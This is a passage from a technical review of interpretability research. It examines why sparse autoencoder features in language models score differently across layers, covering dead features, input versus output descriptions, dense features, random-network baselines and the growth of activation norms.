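The formula gives almost no dead features at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5 and about 30% at γ = 8. The ceiling is 50%, because half of the random rows point away from the average. TopK SAEs have many more dead features, because a feature must also rank among the k largest on at least one token, and at high γ the features with the largest shifts take nearly all the places. The share of features that never rank high enough is roughly Φ(t − 4.26/γ), where t is 2.42 for 64 active features out of 8,192. At γ = 5 this share is 94%.

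Simon and colleagues tested γ on 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. γ's rank correlation with the share of dead features before training was 0.82 for features whose readings are always negative and 0.89 for features that never make the top k. The formula predicts too many dead features where the signal has heavier tails than a normal distribution. At layer 29 of the protein model ESM3, the largest signals reached about 8 standard deviations, enough to activate features that the formula counts as dead.

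Training revives some of these features. Those that only rank too low tend to come back once the dominant features shrink, within about 200,000 steps on artificial data with γ = 20. A feature whose readings are always negative receives no gradient, so it stays dead until the SAE learns an offset that subtracts the average activation from its input. This offset starts at zero and moves slowly. In three image and protein models, it had covered less than 0.3% of the distance it needed to move after 100,000 steps. Starting the offset at the centre of the activations avoids the problem. At layer 24 of ESM3, this reduced the share of dead features at the end of training from about 75% to nearly zero.

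None of this ties feature death to late layers, because feature death depends on γ, which can be high at any layer. In ESM3, with the same SAE configuration throughout, more than 80% of features were dead in early layers and fewer than 20% in later ones, the reverse of the 2023 pattern. Simon and colleagues could reach zero dead features in every language model on which they trained SAEs, but they trained at only one layer per model, near the middle.

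He, Shu and colleagues likewise report that dead features were rarely an issue in their Llama SAEs, even though they used no method to revive them. Their training schedule may have helped. It starts with 4,096 active features per token and reduces the number to 50 over the first tenth of training, so at the start far fewer features rank too low to activate. When they left this step out at layer 15, features did not begin to activate until about a third of the way through training.

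The outlier mechanism may not explain the dead features in Pythia-70M either. Simon and colleagues analysed mainly TopK SAEs on the residual stream, whereas the 2023 dictionaries were trained on MLP activations with an L1 penalty. A sparsity penalty can make more features die during training, which their formula does not cover.

### Does a better fit give better features?

Even if reconstruction did get steadily worse with depth, the features would not necessarily get worse too. In the clinical model, Sainsbury and colleagues used layer 6 features to predict which patients would die, and scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a patient who died receives a higher predicted risk than one who survived. On INSPECT, increasing the number of active features from 8 to 32 raised explained variance from 0.671 to 0.939, but AUC only from 0.916 to 0.938. Both AUC values are inflated because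 the records included events shortly before death.

A fairer test on MIMIC-IV used only the first 48 hours of each record. The SAE at layer 6 explained 0.895 of the variance in the original activations but lost information that mattered for the prediction. Its features reached an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.914 for the original activations and 0.864 for counting the events in the record.

Features at a poorly reconstructed layer can also be fairly coherent. On INSPECT, layer 6 had the lowest explained variance, yet 92.2% of its features drew more than half of their activations from a single category, such as laboratory results or medication. This is a loose criterion because the categories are broad and a common one could dominate many features by chance. However, 61.9% of the features drew more than 80% of their activations from a single category.

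Dead features seem to matter more for what a dictionary finds. At layer 24 of ESM3, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one feature that detected them well. An ordinary SAE with 8,192 features captured 73, while one with 2,048 features captured 100 when its offset started at the centre of the activations. Many dead features could therefore make one layer's dictionary poorer than those of neighbouring layers, and changing the initialisation would remove that cause.

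Paulo and colleagues found that the earliest layers of Gemma-2-9B had the lowest interpretability scores, which is harder to reconcile with the view. If a shortage of active features were the main influence on those scores, the earliest layers should score highest, because their activations have accumulated the least information.

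## The view that tests of input miss what later features do

Cunningham and colleagues also suggested that flaws in the dictionaries may not explain the lower scores of late features. Late features may be as meaningful as early ones, but their meaning may lie in what they make the model write next. A score based on activating text would not measure that effect, so it would underrate them.

Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B, about three quarters of the way through. When it is active, the model tends to write words associated with reputation. The feature activates wherever such a word is likely to come next, and those passages may have little else in common. Its detection score is only 0.6, little better than guessing. Paulo and colleagues call this an output feature, meaning one that causes some easily described property of the model's output.

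Their argument also suggests why the problem should get worse in later layers. To describe the reputation feature by its inputs, the describing model must determine when Gemma would predict a word about reputation, which means repeating much of the computation in the first 32 layers. To describe it by its output, the describing model only has to identify what a list of words has in common. Describing a feature by its inputs therefore gets harder as more layers come before it, but describing it by its output need not.

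Some features need both descriptions. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly in sentences about finance and business competition and that promotes the idea of war. The feature apparently helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which can't be inferred from either fact alone.

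### Input and output scores by layer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned the distinction into two scores for each feature. They start from the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's decoder direction and use no written description. The input and output scores in *SAEExplainer*, by contrast, test such a description.

For the input score, they take 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active, and pick out the token with the highest activation in each. If T is the set of these tokens,

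input score = (tokens in T that are also on the logit lens list) / (all tokens in T)

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature by ten times the activation of the strongest feature at that point. They then look up which token on the list the model now ranks highest. If this token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens,

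P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without

The rank makes little difference in practice. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even at rank 1,000 the first factor is 0.996. The output score is therefore close to the probability that the amplified model gives to the highest-ranked token on the list.

In one example from Arad and colleagues, a feature at layer 8 has different spellings of "primary" at the top of its list. Its input score is 0.822, as it would be if 37 of 45 peak tokens were on the list, but its output score is 0.000005. When they amplified the feature strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary".

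For one feature at layer 22, the list consists of forms of "hair". The feature's input score is 0, so none of the tokens on which it peaks is on the list. Its output score is 0.808, so when the feature is amplified, the model gives one form of "hair" a probability of about 81% after "In my experience,". With moderate amplification, the model continued "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

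Arad and colleagues calculated input and output scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, or 6,800 features. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the median input score fell to near zero and output scores rose considerably. In between, both scores were low. Few features scored highly on both. One that did, at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, had "contact" at the top of its list and made the model write "lenses".

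This is good evidence that features change their role with depth, but weaker evidence that input tests are unfair to late features. An input score of 0 means that a feature peaks on different tokens from those it promotes, but the tokens it peaks on could still be easy to describe. For example, a feature that was active only on the word "trade" and promoted only "war" would have an input score of 0, yet a describing model could describe exactly when it fires.

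The output score can similarly miss the effects of features early in the model. Amplifying the "primary" feature has an effect that is easy to understand, because "school" often follows "primary". The score misses this effect because "school" is apparently not on the feature's list. A near-zero output score at layer 8 may therefore show only that later layers turn the feature into something else before the model chooses a token, not that the feature has no intelligible effect.

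### A test that uses only the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for links between features and tokens without running the model on any text. They examine the two halves of a feature separately. If e is the encoder direction and d the decoder direction, then for each token t

input reading = e · u(t)

output reading = norm(d) · v(t)

Here u(t) is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the start of the residual stream, and v(t) is its vector in the output matrix. The input reading estimates how strongly the token activates the feature. The output reading, which is the logit lens again, estimates how strongly the feature promotes the token.

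Liu and Deng then test whether a feature's highest-ranked tokens belong together. A feature passes if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings that point in similar directions, and if a few of its top 100 tokens stand out clearly from the rest. Liu and Deng set the cutoff for each criterion at the median for one reference layer and apply the same cutoffs at every other layer. For output readings, the reference layer is about two thirds of the way through the model.

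On average, 24.0% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B passed on their output readings. The pass rate was high in the first layers, fell through the middle and rose again towards the end. The pass rate on input readings followed a similar pattern, averaging 24.7% and 25.2% respectively.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the pass rate for output readings started near zero and rose to over 50% at the last layer. The pass rate for input readings was very high in the first layers but negligible after the first third of the model.

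The cutoffs are arbitrary, and moving them changes the averages but mostly preserves the pattern across layers. When Liu and Deng moved them from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the reference layer, the average for output readings in Gemma-2-9B fell from 50.5% to 10.0%. The ranking of the layers by output readings hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original ranking in all three models. The ranking by input readings was less stable, with correlations as low as 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B.

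A language model, given only the top five tokens of each feature, rated which lists were coherent, and its ratings largely matched the test's results. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect. The comparison included only features that had passed all three criteria or failed all three, so it left out the hardest cases.

Liu and Deng checked that output readings correspond to real effects by removing features while the model was running. They took up to 100 passing features from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, ran the model on the passage where each feature is most active, and set the feature to zero at its peak. They then recorded how much the logit of the feature's top token changed. For comparison, they did the same with a feature that had failed all three criteria but had a decoder vector of nearly the same length and was active at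 the same position.

| Model and layer | Median logit change, passing feature | Median logit change, failing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 |

Across the 16 layers, the passing feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs. The effects grew towards the end of both models. A change of 7.13 multiplies or divides a token's odds relative to an unaffected token by about 1,250, compared with only 2.3 for a change of 0.82.

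The comparison is somewhat biased towards the passing features. Each was tested on the passage where it was most active, while its partner only had to be active there. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the decoder vectors but not the strength of the activations, so they may have removed much less when they removed the partner. They also measured the token that the passing feature favoured most. Still, the overall change in the model's predictions was far larger for the passing features, so the choice of token can't explain the whole difference.

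### Why tied embeddings produce a U

Liu and Deng attribute the different shapes to how the two models handle tokens. Gemma 2 has tied embeddings, so it uses the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output, while Llama-3.1-8B has a separate output matrix.

Suppose the embedding of "primary" is (1, 0) and that of "school" is (0, 1). A feature at layer 1 that detects "primary" will have a decoder direction close to (1, 0), because it has to reconstruct that embedding. With tied embeddings, its output reading is 1 for "primary" and 0 for "school". The logit lens therefore puts "primary" at the top of the list, although the model has just read the word and is unlikely to write it next. With a separate output matrix, the vectors for the two tokens might be (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, −0.7). The readings are then 0.1 and 0.2, and the list doesn't show what the feature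 detects.

On this account, the left arm of Gemma's U consists largely of features that recognise tokens, which show up because the unembedding matrix contains the same vectors as the embedding matrix. The right arm consists of features that promote tokens. In Llama, each reading picks up only one of the two groups, so each arm has its own curve. The encoder and decoder vectors of a feature also point in similar directions in the Gemma dictionaries, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (0.55 in early layers), while the similarity is much lower in the Llama dictionaries.

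This affects how far the input score of Arad and colleagues can be trusted on models other than Gemma. The score compares the tokens that activate a feature with a list from the output matrix. They considered whether the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and answered that many features have high input scores even at layers 0 and 1, including a layer 1 feature that fires on the symbol delta and scores 0.867. Tied embeddings would explain why the method works so early in Gemma. On Llama-3.1-8B, a feature that detected delta perfectly could have an input score of 0. Comparing the activating tokens with the feature's input readings instead would avoid the problem.

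The explanation is plausible but rests on one model with untied embeddings. The Llama dictionaries also differ from Gemma's in design and have twice as many features. The layer 5 row in the table suggests early features in Gemma-2-9B do have some effect on their own top tokens, although the figures don't show whether it is a rise or a fall. Comparing two language models that differ only in whether they tie their embeddings would be a better test.

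### Describing and scoring features by their effects

If the fault lies with the test, showing the describer what a feature does to the output should help. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways of describing a feature:

- MaxAct, the usual method, gives the describing model the passages that activate the feature most.
- VocabProj gives it the top and bottom 50 tokens from the logit lens.
- TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 short random prompts and gives it the tokens whose logits change most.

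Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions on features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B. Their output test is the same three-way choice as in *SAEExplainer*, where chance is one in three. For residual-stream features, the judge was right for 49% of the MaxAct descriptions, 57% of the VocabProj ones and 55% of the TokenChange ones. MaxAct was better than the other two at predicting which sentences activate a feature. Descriptions that combined activating passages with output tokens beat each method used alone on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used output tokens to find inputs that activate some supposedly dead features, so a search through a fixed body of text can miss features altogether.

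The intervention score of Paulo and colleagues puts a number on how well a description z fits a feature's effect:

S = average of [log p(z | text with the feature amplified) − log p(z | normal text)]

where p is the probability that a second model gives to the description. If the log probability rises from −12 to −9, then S is 3, and the description has become about 20 times more likely. Paulo and colleagues fix the size of the shift in the model's predictions because a researcher could otherwise get a high score from almost any feature by amplifying it until the model repeated a single word.

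In Gemma-2-9B, this score rises with depth, which fits the view that late features have clear effects. But late layers are closer to the output, so an output test may favour them just as an input test may favour early ones. Keeping the shift in predictions the same size at every layer doesn't make its content equally easy to recognise at each one.

More recently, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that writes separate descriptions of what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. It tests each description and revises those that fail. The team ran the agent on features from layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 of Gemma-2-2B. Among features whose input and output descriptions were both reliable, the two descriptions had different meanings for 70.7%. In one illustration, a feature responds to words about cats and promotes "cute"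 and "lovely".

The agent's output descriptions scored 66.7% on a sample of 100 features, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange, and their scores varied less across layers. Weak descriptions may therefore have caused some of the variation between layers in earlier output tests.

However, the same study fits poorly with the strongest form of the view. The agent's descriptions of activating text scored 91.4% on those 100 features. Evidently, a feature's inputs can be easy to describe even when the feature promotes something quite different from what activates it.

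The earlier tests of activating text in Gemma-2-9B also give the view little support, since they show no steady decline in the late layers. Nor does the view easily explain the decline in GPT-2 small, where the inspectors saw the tokens each feature promoted. It fits the Pythia-70M results best, and describing that model's late features again with their output tokens would test it directly.

### Dense features

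Dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens, give the view clearer support. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied features active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma-2-2B. To test whether these features were an accident of training, Sun and colleagues removed their directions from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features, which suggests that dense features correspond to something in the residual stream.

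The kinds of dense features change with depth. Before layer 10, many track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence or paragraph. Others in the early layers respond to nouns, verbs and other content words rather than words like "the". In the middle layers, some stay active over long stretches of text on one subject. Near the end, features that control the output become the main kind, and the number of dense features rises in the last two layers.

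One group of features in the final layer promotes or suppresses tokens by their first letter. For 114 features at layer 25, at least 90 of the 100 tokens that each feature affects most start with the same letter, and 21 of these features are dense. Knowing that such a feature promotes tokens starting with "M" is far more useful than knowing the varied text in which it is active.

Another group of features seems to control how confident the model's predictions are, but this can't be seen from the text that activates them or from the logit lens. These features write in directions that have almost no effect through the output matrix, so they promote no particular token directly. But they add to the length of the residual stream vector, and the final normalisation divides by that length, which shrinks every logit. For example, a token with a logit of 4 is 7.4 times as likely as one with a logit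 of 2, but only 2.7 times as likely if normalisation halves both logits.

Sun and colleagues found one pair of features whose activation closely tracked the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how evenly they spread probability over tokens. Removing the pair lowered the entropy. The effect was much smaller when they prevented the normalisation from adjusting, as expected if the pair acts through the normalisation.

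These features show that a feature can have an identifiable function and still fail the usual tests, but there are too few of them to explain a difference between layers. The 21 dense letter features make up 20% of the dense features at layer 25, so that layer has only about 100 dense features in a dictionary of some 16,000. Sun and colleagues also explained fewer than half of the dense features they studied.

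### The gap in the middle

Testing only the inputs of features does not fully explain the differences between layers in Gemma 2, because features in the middle layers score low on both the input and output measures used by Arad and colleagues. These features also form the bottom of the U-shaped curve that Liu and Deng found. The two results are not independent, since both rely on the logit lens and the same family of SAEs.

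Part of the answer may be that both measures depend on particular tokens. A feature for legal argument could fire on any word in a contract and make many different words slightly more likely. It would fail both measures, although a describer could easily name it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) raises the related possibility that a feature can contribute coherently to the output without always promoting the same tokens.

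Some dense features in the middle layers seem to behave this way. They often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and what each member stands for depends on the passage, so no single description would fit it across texts. One pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues amplified one member of a pair, the model's continuation moved towards the matching subject. For the pairs that worked best, a judge was unsure in only 2 to 5% of cases when given examples from the same text, but in 53 to 80% when the examples came from other texts.

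Liu and Deng give a different reply, that many middle-layer features serve attention. In each attention head, a position sends out a query, every earlier position and the position itself offer a key, and the head reads most from the positions whose keys match the query best. A feature can change what a position looks for, or how strongly it attracts attention, without being tied to any token. To detect this, Liu and Deng multiply decoder directions by the next layer's query and key matrices. For features i and j, the match in one head is

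s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √(head dimension)

In Gemma 2, the average match was negative in the early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle. In most layers, the features that failed the token test had stronger matches than those that passed, though the two groups overlapped considerably.

The upside-down U is weaker evidence than it looks, because a higher average match in Gemma's middle layers need not change what the heads read. A head converts matches into shares of attention with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between matches. Matches of 1, 2 and 3 therefore give exactly the same shares as 101, 102 and 103. Liu and Deng themselves use this fact to explain why Llama's matches can be negative at nearly every layer.

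Their experiments with removing features are more convincing evidence of the features' role. They call a feature a query specialist if ten keys receive over 95% of its simulated attention in at least one head. By this definition, 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B, 40% in Gemma-2-2B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B are query specialists. In 93 to 100% of pairs, removing a specialist changed the relevant head's attention pattern more than removing a comparable feature did. Features that look meaningless from the tokens that activate them may therefore still do something specific.

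But Liu and Deng found specialists at every depth, not just in the middle layers. In Gemma-2-9B, removing one had the largest effect at layer 5, the earliest layer they tested. Measuring how much of the gap attention explains would require counting, at each layer, how many of the features that fail both token tests are specialists.

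## The view that early features score well because they are simple

Late features may also score lower because they are harder to describe, even if the dictionary has found the right features and the test is fair. On this view, a layer's score mostly reflects how simple its features are. A feature that is active on a single word can be fully described by naming that word, and any judge can apply the description. When a feature depends on the rest of the sentence or paragraph, the describing model has to find the pattern and the judge has to recognise it in new text.

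### From word senses to long passages

The idea goes back at least to *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, in which Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) used sparse coding to break down the activations of BERT, a 12-layer language model. Sparse coding finds the coefficients for each activation iteratively instead of with an encoder. The researchers learned one dictionary for all the layers so they could follow the same direction through the model. For each direction, they averaged the 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer and found the layer where this average peaked.

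Directions that peaked early usually represented one sense of a word. One was active on the word "left". At layer 0 its strongest activations covered several senses, at layer 2 most of them meant "departed", and at layer 4 all of them did. Its activation at layer 4 was enough to tell the verb from other uses of "left" with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech reached 96.3%.

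Directions that peaked after layer 6 represented longer patterns. One responded to a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest activations fitted this pattern at layer 4 or layer 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. The patterns that Yun and colleagues call high-level span even more text. One direction was active where a passage repeated itself, whatever the words, and another at the start of a biography.

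These are selected examples, and Yun and colleagues had to read the passages to separate mid-level from high-level directions, because the two kinds have similar curves. The late patterns also have short descriptions. "Repeated text" is no longer than "left, in the sense of departed", so descriptions may become harder to find with depth, rather than harder to state. The early directions also persisted in later layers, with gradually falling weight. A late dictionary should therefore still contain many simple features, which would reduce any fall in the average score.

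### Stages of inference

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose a similar progression for models that predict the next token. They deleted single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighbouring ones, and measured how much the predictions changed. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, but most layers in the middle could be removed with little harm. From this and other measurements they infer four overlapping stages:

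1. Detokenisation: the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the next layers build increasingly abstract features, moving from syntax to meaning, but make little progress towards a prediction.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about halfway, many components together turn these features into candidates for the next token.
4. Residual sharpening: the last layers suppress unlikely candidates and remove features that are no longer useful.

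Only the first half of this sequence clearly supports the view. In the second half, the activations move back towards particular tokens, so features might become simple again, at least when described by their outputs. The hardest features would then lie near the middle, which is closer to the dip reported in *SAEExplainer* than to a steady fall. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative, and they base the claim about growing abstraction on other kinds of earlier studies, not on SAE features.

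### What describing models miss

Cunningham and colleagues warned in 2023 that models that describe features can miss patterns centred on a neighbouring token. Two features of Pythia-6.9B, a 32-layer model, suggest why a bad description might lower the scores of late features more than those of early ones. Heap and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B describe both features and scored the descriptions with fuzzing, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

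At layer 0, all five published examples for one feature contain a name beginning with "Kre", such as Kreiger or Kreber. The feature's description is "words starting with 'Re'" that often indicate repetition or renewal. It is wrong about the meaning but still scored 0.961, presumably because the spelling is close enough for the judge to find the right tokens. At layer 28, all five examples for another feature concern Procter & Gamble, but the description mentions only short fragments of words, and it scored 0.713. The describing model seems to have used only the marked piece of the name and not the text around it, and a judge could not identify the company from the description.

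Newer describing models have not clearly closed the gap between early and late features, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly at layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B. Testing and revising descriptions, as the agent in *From Input to Output* does, may help more than using a stronger model. But the agent's high score on activating text is an average, so late features may still have done worse than early ones.

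### SAEs trained on random networks

If simple features are enough for a high score, a network that has learned nothing should also score well. Heap and colleagues tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 32 active features and a dictionary 64 times as wide as the stream, and scored 100 features per SAE. They compared five versions of each model:

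- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised models overlapped across the layers tested, while the control stayed near chance. The randomised models scored relatively low at 70 million parameters, but the gap with the trained models narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B with their own test and found only slightly higher scores for the trained model.

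One feature at layer 16 of a randomised Pythia-6.9B (with trained embeddings) is active on the word "record" and scored 0.969. It can exist because random layers preserve much of the structure of their input. Suppose an activation is 2g₁ + 1g₂ and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. The result, 2(Wg₁) + 1(Wg₂), still has two active parts, but they point in new directions, which an SAE can learn. In toy experiments, a random MLP block also seemed to make its input easier to express with a few features. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this effect or the preservation of structure matters more in transformers.

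The SAE itself probably contributes to these scores. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) scored the neurons of randomly initialised MLP blocks without training an SAE on them. At layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, these neurons scored 0.68, against 0.78 for an SAE on the trained block's output. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.66 and 0.82.

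A high score at an early layer may therefore show only that certain words are rare and can still be identified from the activations. The data also matter. Heap and colleagues point to earlier work on chess-playing models, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that rare items in language tend to correspond to concepts, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare.

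### How abstract are the features?

To find the difference that the scores missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature spreads its activation over different tokens. They took the passages with the strongest activations, calculated the share p(t) of the total activation that fell on each token t, and computed the entropy of these shares:

entropy = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

A feature that is active only on "record" has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as the activation spreads more evenly over more tokens. Average entropy increased with depth in the trained models but not in the randomised models, where it also tended to be lower.

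Heap and colleagues also published details of two randomly chosen features from each layer they tested in the trained Pythia-6.9B:

| Layer | Entropy of the two features | Fuzzing scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009, 0.050 | 0.961, 0.970 |
| 4 | 0.096, 0.233 | 0.993, 0.841 |
| 8 | 0.097, 0.057 | 0.797, 0.962 |
| 12 | 0.443, 0.164 | 0.839, 0.967 |
| 16 | 0.414, 0.544 | 0.957, 0.867 |
| 20 | 0.639, 0.434 | 0.900, 0.769 |
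| 24 | 0.738, 0.448 | 0.698, 0.795 |
| 28 | 0.423, 0.484 | 0.713, 0.625 |

Average entropy rises from 0.14 in the first four layers to 0.52 in the last four, while the average score falls from 0.92 to 0.79. The view predicts both changes, but the sample is tiny. With eight features in each group, the 0.13 fall in score has a margin of error of about 0.10.

Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. A feature for all punctuation marks would have high entropy although it is simple. BERT needed four layers to separate the senses of "left", yet the direction for that word would have almost no entropy.

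High entropy does not always make a feature hard to describe. In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, features with higher entropy generally had lower scores. This correlation was weaker in the trained model, where some features had both high entropy and high scores. For example, a layer 20 feature that responds to parts of surnames scored 0.900 with an entropy of 0.639. A high score combined with high entropy is better evidence of learned structure than a high score alone, because the randomised models rarely produced that combination.

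### Does the score fall as features get more complex?

If features become steadily more complex with depth and complexity lowers the score, the score should fall steadily too. The attention features of GPT-2 small roughly fit this, but detection and fuzzing scores in Gemma-2-9B were lowest in the earliest layers. Pythia-1B is a more direct counterexample, because Heap and colleagues measured entropy and scores on the same SAEs and found that entropy rose with depth while the scores showed no overall decline.

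Scores fell with depth in the Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. However, Heap and colleagues describe the fall as general and say the different versions performed similarly. If scores also fall with depth in the randomised networks, learned abstraction cannot be the whole cause, because the features of those networks do not become more complex with depth.

Training SAEs on too little data can also make scores decline with depth. When Heap and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens, the scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and dropped sharply with depth. This could still fit a weaker version of the view, in which complex features take more data to learn. But for the models with 70 and 410 million parameters, increasing the training data from 100 million to 1 billion tokens left the results much the same.

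Poor reconstruction doesn't always lower feature scores. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with four active features and dictionaries only twice as wide as the residual stream were clearly worse at reconstruction than the standard SAEs, but their features scored about as well.

Comparing features with the same token diversity at different layers could help separate complexity from poor fit. If the difference in scores disappeared, complexity would be the likely cause. In the table above, seven features have an entropy between 0.41 and 0.55. The three at layers 12 and 16 have an average score of 0.89, and the four at layers 20 to 28 have an average score of 0.73. The sample is small, but token diversity doesn't seem to account for all of the fall. The rest could come from poor fit, from bad descriptions like the one for Procter & Gamble, or from a dependence on long contexts that entropy doesn't measure.

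Sorting features by hand would test the view more directly. Ye and colleagues did this for 50 features of an SAE trained on MLP outputs at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. One annotator judged 6 superficial (tied to a particular word or punctuation mark, for example), 9 conceptual and 35 uninterpretable. If the view is right, early layers should have more superficial features and later layers more conceptual ones. If later layers had more uninterpretable features instead, those features might be badly fitted or just too complex for the annotator to recognise.

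### Feature sensitivity

Testing whether a feature fires reliably could help distinguish those two cases. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) give GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature, ask for ten similar ones, and record the share of the new passages on which the feature fires. They leave out any written description of the feature because including one in early trials made the new passages less likely to activate it. They believe the descriptions were sometimes too general.

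Features can be easy to interpret and still miss many of the cases they should detect. Tian and colleagues found 1,347 features with an autointerpretability score of at least 0.9 in an SAE with about a million features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages meant to activate them, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The failures were seldom due to poor passages. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% for passages that did activate it.

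One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" does not activate because a more specific one such as "algebra" activates instead. Wider dictionaries had lower average sensitivity.

A complex feature that is well fitted should have high sensitivity even if its description scores badly, whereas a badly fitted feature should fail to activate on many similar passages. Tian and colleagues report Gemma results only for layer 12, so sensitivity still has to be compared across layers. That comparison would need some care with complex features, because GPT-4.1-mini might fail to reproduce a subtle pattern, and the human check covered only easily interpreted features.

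The selection of features would also have to change. Tian and colleagues shortened each example to the active token and ten tokens on either side, and dropped features that no longer fired on at least 90% of the shortened examples. This removes many of the features that depend on longer contexts, which should be found in later layers if the view is right. It would be useful to measure the share of features dropped at each layer, because a rise with depth would be direct evidence that later features need more context.

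## The view that activation scale and training settings cause the variation

On this view, part of the variation between layers comes from training SAEs with the same settings at every layer, and would disappear if researchers adjusted the settings. The explanations so far assume that these settings have the same effect at every layer, but activation vectors usually get longer as they pass through a transformer, and the usual SAE loss depends on their length. One set of settings can therefore produce an SAE with few active features per token at one layer and many more at another.

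### How activation norms grow

In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to roughly 8.3-fold (1.045⁴⁸) over the whole model. The growth is steadiest between layers 5 and 41, where the norm increases by a factor of 4.9. These figures exclude the first token, whose norm changes differently across layers.

The favoured explanation for the growth is that normalisation makes it easier for a layer to outweigh old content than to cancel it. If an early layer has written a vector v that is no longer useful, a later block would have to write −v at the right length to cancel it, but the block receives only the normalised stream, which gives no direct information about that length. It can more easily outweigh v with larger new content. If every layer writes 4.5% more than the one before, v itself stays the same but shrinks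 by a factor of 3.7 relative to the newest content over 30 layers. At least part of the growth comes from the weights, because the MLP blocks in layers 30 to 43 produce exponentially larger outputs even on random inputs of constant size. Any explanation of why training produces such weights is still a guess.

The stream would grow somewhat even if no layer needed to outweigh old content. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) treats the outputs of L layers as independent vectors of length 1, whose sum has a typical length of √L. After 16 layers the stream has a length of about 4, so the next layer's update must also have a length of about 4 to have a comparable influence. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) also notes that a smaller update would have little effect. An update of length 5 at a right angle to the stream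 turns a stream of length 10 by 27 degrees, but a stream of length 83 by only 3 degrees.

The norm also grows in newer models, but by very different amounts. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, measured a 4.4-fold increase in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers they analysed, 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small and only 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes growth of several orders of magnitude between the input embeddings and the final layers as common. However, the norm falls in some models from EleutherAI, the organisation that trained Pythia.

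A layer's output doesn't always outweigh the existing content of the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers in the second half, except the last few, change the stream much less relative to its norm than the earlier layers do.

### What a fixed penalty does to longer activations

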